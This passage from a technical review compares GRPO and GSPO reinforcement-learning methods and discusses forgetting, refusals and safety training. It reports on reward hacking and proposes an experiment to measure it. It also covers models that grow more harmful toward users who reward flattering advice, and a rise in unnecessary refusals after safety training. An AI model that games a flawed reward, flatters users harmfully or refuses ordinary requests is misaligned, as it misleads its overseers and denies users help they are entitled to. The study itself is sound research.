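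*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann et al., 2026) uses another kind of weight, which does address flaws in the reward. The method calculates how much the final layer of a reward model would have to change to reverse the sign of a response's advantage. It then multiplies the advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is this distance and $\epsilon$ sets the degree of caution. With $\epsilon=0.5$, a response with $\Delta=5$ keeps 90% of its advantage and one with $\Delta=0.6$ keeps only 17%. The method reduced hacking and had the highest win rate in most of the paper's tests on summarisation and instruction following. Importance weights cannot correct for flaws in the reward, because they compare two policies' probabilities and contain no information about whether the reward is right.

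### The experiment that would isolate the weight

A limited search of recent preprints found no experiment that compares GRPO and GSPO by training the same model on an exploitable reward, but it could have missed one. Lyu and colleagues' setup would suit such a test because it controls how often the model produces each exploit before training.

The experiment should vary the weight and the clipping rule separately. Combining three weights (token, GSPO's and none) with two clipping rules (by token and by response) gives six versions. All would start from the same model and use the same advantages, averaging rule, learning rate and penalty for drift. Each batch would need several updates, because clipping would have little effect otherwise. The clipping ranges should allow similar overall changes in the policy, so that one rule is not much stricter than the other.

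GSPO is predicted to restrain exploits of about ten tokens more than GRPO does, and to restrain exploits inside responses of several thousand tokens less. An experiment that includes both kinds of exploit would test this. Planting a rare but valid solution method at the same frequency as the exploit would show whether a rule slows hacking in particular or all rare behaviour.

A second, more reliable verifier should check the responses without affecting the reward. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) uses such a verifier to classify every response as a correct answer, a hack or a failure. Comparisons of token-level and sequence-level weights should use equal levels of measured reward as well as equal numbers of updates, because an algorithm that learns slowly will look safer after the same number of updates.

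Running each of the six versions ten times would take about 290 GPU hours, based on the average of 4.8 per run in the study by Lyu and colleagues, which used about 242 in total. Long responses and extra updates would increase this total. If all six versions have the same true reward at each level of measured reward, the choice of weight and clipping affects only how fast the model learns to hack. If the true rewards differ, the design would show whether the weight or the clipping rule causes the difference.

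## Whether learned dispositions last

A model may or may not keep the habits it learns in training when it is later used, whether bad ones such as exploiting a flawed reward or good ones such as admitting ignorance. Importance weights and clipping can influence which habits form, but there seems to be no direct test of whether token-level and sequence-level weights lead to different lasting habits. The evidence is indirect and comes from research on how much reinforcement learning makes models forget, how much it narrows their behaviour, and how it affects refusals.

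### What counts as a disposition

A disposition is a behavioural tendency that also appears on prompts outside the training set. A lasting disposition must survive further training as well.

A high training reward is evidence only about the training prompts, and stable training curves add little to it. In their December 2025 study, Zheng and colleagues expect stable training to carry a lower risk of unexpected behaviour, but the entropy and engine mismatch they monitored on mathematics problems would not reveal a change in how the model answers a medical question.

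Even on the training problems, a model can change a lot with little effect on its average entropy. Suppose it solves a problem by algebra half the time and by geometry the other half. This choice adds $\ln 2\approx0.69$ to the entropy of the whole response, or about 0.0007 per token in a 1,000-token solution. The model could therefore lose one of the methods entirely without a visible change in its average entropy.

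### Higher accuracy and fewer admissions of ignorance

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 competition problems. Every prompt invited the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. All the problems had answers, so this reply never earned a reward. After training, the models were much worse at recognising questions that have no answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the unanswerable word problems in the UMWP test before training and 8% after. The base model Qwen2.5-7B refused only 1% after training, although its accuracy on solvable problems had followed a fairly smooth curve during training.

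Suppose that, in a group of eight responses to a solvable problem, two are right, five are wrong and one is "I don't know". GRPO and GSPO both give the refusal an advantage of −0.58, the same as a wrong answer. The importance weight does not cause this penalty, so even the exact gradient would make refusals less probable on such problems. Because the model uses the same parameters for all problems, this change can spread to problems that have no answer.

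Song and colleagues also replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for refusing them. The table shows the results after training, in per cent.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary training | Qwen2.5-7B, with unanswerable problems | Instruct version, ordinary training | Instruct version, with unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, unanswerable word problems | 1 | 81 | 8 | 85 |
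| Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | 1 | 94 | 9 | 99 |
| Accuracy, MATH-500 | 70 | 70 | 72 | 72 |
| Accuracy, GSM8K | 90 | 88 | 90 | 85 |

The new habit spread from mathematics to factual questions, so it meets the definition of a disposition. But these tests did not measure how often the models refused factual questions that do have answers. A smaller mathematics model barely changed when 10% of the problems were unanswerable, and needed 30% to pick up the habit.

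Other kinds of refusal may be less fragile. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards can improve reasoning without weakening safety guardrails. The two results are compatible because a reward for correct mathematics directly penalises answering "I don't know" but does not directly penalise refusing harmful requests.

### Different starting models with similar scores

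Zheng and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuning a model receives before reinforcement learning still matters after long reinforcement learning. They made three versions of a small mixture-of-experts model, each fine-tuned on responses from a different stronger model: Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, DeepSeek-R1-0528 or gpt-oss-120b. They then trained all three with MiniRL and vanilla Routing Replay. Each batch of 4,096 responses was used for two updates, and responses could be up to 65,536 tokens long. The three versions reached comparable final scores on competition mathematics. Zheng and colleagues conclude that differences due to the initial fine-tuning should vanish with enough reinforcement learning.

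The experiment supports this conclusion only for mathematics scores, since its benchmarks did not cover refusals, honesty or behaviour in conversation. It also used the same token weight throughout. The three versions could have inherited different habits from their teachers, and a reward for correct answers creates no pressure for those habits to become alike. Models with equal mathematics scores can behave very differently. Song and colleagues' two versions of Qwen2.5-7B both scored 70% on MATH-500, but one refused 1% of the unanswerable word problems and the other refused 81%.

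### How a weight could affect other prompts

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, use a simple formula for how training on one response changes the probability of another. They apply it to responses to the same prompt, but the calculation also works across prompts. Let $z$ be a refusal of some unrelated request. If the trainer makes one small update on response $y$ with learning rate $\eta$, the log-probability of $z$ changes by about

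$$\eta\sum_t c_t\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $c_t$ is the token's advantage times its importance weight, or zero if clipping drops the token. The dot product measures how much the two pieces of text depend on the same parameters in the same way. The weight can therefore strengthen or weaken an effect on other prompts, and clipping can remove part of it, but the advantage and the dot product determine its direction for each token.

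Over many updates, this could change dispositions in several ways:

| Possible route | How weights or clipping could contribute | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Total drift from the starting model | noisy or poorly limited updates move the model further | drift and forgetting, without varying the unit of the weight |
| Loss of variety | rare methods stop receiving reinforcement | loss of solution methods under GRPO, DAPO and GSPO |
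| A bias that repeats at every update | capped weights or clipping keep pushing the same way | entropy, token probabilities and the use of code in mathematics |

The evidence on repeated bias comes mainly from the experiments on score centering and random rewards. Those experiments did not test whether the bias also changes refusals or honesty on unrelated prompts.

### Drift and forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, the best-known account of drift, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use. They used either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate given answers. They then tested earlier abilities such as general knowledge, following instructions and programming. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained with GRPO had forgotten much less.

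Shenfeld and colleagues found that they could predict forgetting from the KL divergence between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$ on prompts from the new task, $\mathbb{E}_x[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)]$. A quadratic function of this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among language models. In a small image-classification task, where they could train to convergence, it explained 96%, compared with 34% for the total size of the parameter changes.

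Their explanation starts from what happens when a model samples answers and keeps only the correct ones. If $p$ is the model's distribution, $P$ its chance of being right and $q^*$ the distribution of the kept answers, then any distribution $q$ that contains only correct answers satisfies

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,q^*)+\log\frac1P.$$

The divergence is smallest when $q=q^*$. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 10% of the time, and a wrong answer the rest of the time. Keeping only its correct answers produces a 75:25 mixture of the two, with a divergence of 0.92. Training it to always give the rarer correct answer produces a divergence of 2.30. Under further assumptions, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training converges to the fully correct policy closest to the starting model. The theorem uses the reverse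 divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, which predicted forgetting slightly less well in the image task (93%).

This theory assumes fresh responses, and Shenfeld and colleagues did not study algorithms that learn from stale ones, where the choice of weight matters. PPO's clipping doesn't ensure that the model stays close to the starting model, because it only limits the distance from a recent copy.

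Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, agree that training on the model's own fresh responses protects earlier abilities, but they found a weaker link with KL divergence. The table shows how many percentage points Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average accuracy fell on other tasks, which included two safety tests.

| New task | Supervised fine-tuning | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
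| Following instructions | 27.8 | 7.7 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 38.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 36.4 | −0.8 | −0.5 |

Across the models, methods and tasks tested, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. That figure pools tasks whose divergences ranged from below 1 to above 1,000, so it does not rule out a close relationship within one task. But even within a task, more divergence did not always mean more forgetting. When Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct learned general knowledge, imitating its own earlier correct answers gave a smaller divergence than imitating a larger model (39.3 versus 48.4) but a larger loss (34.6 versus 28.9 points).

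The second of those methods resembles reinforcement learning on extremely stale data with no importance weights and no penalties for wrong answers. It caused severe forgetting in several experiments. Generating new responses before each pass through the data led to little or no forgetting, which suggests that moderate staleness is tolerable, at least in supervised fine-tuning. The GRPO runs made each update immediately after sampling, so token and sequence weights would have produced the same updates, apart from any effect of engine mismatch.

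Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, 2026) report a clearer exception. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and then continued with Dr. GRPO. The final model kept more of its earlier abilities than the fine-tuned one, even though it had a larger KL divergence from the starting model. It also kept about 68% of the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that the starting model relied on for the science task, compared with 52% after fine-tuning alone. However, they measured divergence on the tests of earlier abilities, whereas *RL's Razor* measures it on the new task, so the result does not directly contradict the original claim.

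Theory also suggests when forgetting should be small. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a mixture of one old and one new behaviour. Supervised training on only the new behaviour eventually removes the old one, whereas reinforcement learning with a KL penalty barely disturbs it if the two overlap little and the training target still includes both. Refusals in Song and colleagues' experiment lacked this protection because answerable and unanswerable problems look alike and the reward never favoured refusing.

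### Loss of variety under three algorithms

The study by Huang, Xu and Li comes closest to comparing the weights. They trained Qwen and Phi models with GRPO, DAPO, GSPO and two versions of GRPO that penalised divergence from a reference model. All the runs eventually collapsed on the 2026 AIME. Tests with prompts that asked for particular solution methods showed that the models had increasingly lost access to some of those methods.

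Huang, Xu and Li define a strategy as a group of responses that updates tend to reinforce or suppress together. Among correct solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two that used the same recognisable method were much more likely to reinforce each other than two that used different methods. The researchers also prove that, under certain conditions, GRPO, DAPO and GSPO all concentrate nearly all probability on one strategy. The proof assumes that the trainer replaces the old policy after every step, which keeps the importance weights close to 1. It therefore cannot show how the algorithms differ on very stale data.

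Weighting whole responses did not prevent the loss of variety in these experiments, although GSPO's different clipping may also have affected this result. The proposed remedy prompts the model with several solution methods and balances progress among them, which improved accuracy by up to 13.4 percentage points. It addresses variety directly and does not depend on a new importance weight.

### Safety training with GRPO

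A model can also fail to acquire a safe disposition in the first place. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, trained four reasoning models on harmful requests with a reward of 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. In about half of the groups of eight, every response was unsafe, so the group provided no training signal, whatever the importance weight. The researchers call this advantage collapse. If a model responds safely with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ responses contains both kinds is

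$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G.$$

For $G=8$, this is 99% when $p=0.5$ but only 8% when $p=0.01$.

On difficult requests, unsafe responses remained common and became more varied, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues call unsafe diversification. They attribute it to the entropy bonus, a term in the objective that rewards varied output. When the advantages vanish, only this bonus and the KL penalty remain. If the two terms have equal strength and a model chooses between two unsafe replies with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their formula moves the probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25, which raises entropy without making the model safer.

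The next table gives the average error, in per cent, over three tests with harmful requests and one test of unnecessary refusals. Beacon, the researchers' method, adds examples of safe responses, keeps the most informative comparisons and treats harmless requests separately.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6 | 24.9 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6 | 15.5 | 1.9 |
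| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 43.7 | 24.7 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.1 | 16.1 | 6.3 |

With GRPO, the last model became safer on harmful requests, but its rate of unnecessary refusals rose from 0.4% to 25.6%. A single safety score would not show this increase. The study describes GRPO with token weights and does not compare it with a sequence-weighted version.

Earlier safety training can also affect what a model learns from a bad reward. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) trained 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three simulated settings. Every run used GRPO for 300 steps, with three random seeds for each model and setting. Half of the simulated users rewarded short-sighted or flattering advice, and the researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated them than the other users.

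In a life-coaching setting, larger models were less harmful, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. Larger models were more harmful when a general assistant gave advice about risky actions (+0.81) and on political questions (+0.72). Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the reversal to features of the settings, such as the model's assigned role. Most existing safety tests did not predict which models would become harmful. Comparing the models gives only indirect evidence about safety training, because they differed in many other ways.

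Here too, reward predicted harm poorly. In the life-coaching setting, the three largest Qwen1.5 models finished with similar rewards. The 4-billion-parameter model showed no increase in harm during the first half of training, but then became more harmful than even the two smallest models.

Eshuijs and colleagues argue that training on a model's own responses preserves some protection, because the model can reinforce only behaviour it already produces. They argue that off-policy training can bypass this protection. The argument is strongest for responses from another source. Slightly stale responses come from a recent copy of the same model, so they should rarely introduce behaviour that the current model would never produce. The study used GRPO throughout and did not test different importance weights.

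### What later training stages overwrite

*ACLArena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed one model through four stages of training: mathematics, web search, online shopping support and instruction following. Each row of the table gives the scores after one stage.

| After training on | Mathematics (2026 AIME) | Search (Natural Questions) | Shopping support | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
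| Nothing yet | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| Mathematics | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| Search | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| Shopping support | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| Following instructions | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |

The gains in mathematics lasted through search training but were lost after training on shopping support. Reinforcement learning may not have caused the loss, because the search and shopping stages both began with supervised fine-tuning. The final stage used only reinforcement learning and did not train on search, yet it restored much of the search ability. The model had therefore kept some of that ability but had trouble using it, so a low score at one checkpoint does not prove that an ability is permanently lost.

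Wang, Wang and colleagues also took text written by the mathematics-trained model and checked whether later versions ranked the same next tokens first. They almost always did where the original model had been confident (low entropy), and most changes occurred where it had been unsure. Mathematics accuracy still fell from 25.8% to 6.0%, so the stability of the low-entropy choices did not preserve the ability.

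Even a single stage of training can make a model forget some abilities more than others. In *CapTrack* (2026), GRPO training on legal tasks lowered scores by roughly 4% across groups of abilities, but a Llama model lost more in following instructions and keeping to a required format. Neither this experiment nor *ACLArena* tests whether the choice between token-level and sequence-level importance weights affects which abilities a model keeps.

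### The missing comparison

Searches of recent preprints found no study that changes only whether the importance weight is computed per token or per sequence and then measures forgetting, refusals or honesty. Yao and colleagues compared training rewards in a preliminary test of GSPO without its importance weight, but models with similar reward curves may still behave differently on other prompts.

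Researchers could fill this gap by extending the experiment proposed for reward hacking. They would also measure each model's KL divergence from the starting model, to see whether drift explains any difference, and test the models on unanswerable questions, harmful requests, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They would then give all the trained models the same second stage of training on an unrelated task and repeat the tests, since only the repeated tests can show which dispositions last.

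Detecting small differences would require several runs. With the 600 unanswerable word problems that Song and colleagues used and refusal rates near 30%, the choice of questions alone gives the difference between two models a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. A five-point gap between one run of each kind would therefore be weak evidence, even before allowing for differences between random seeds.
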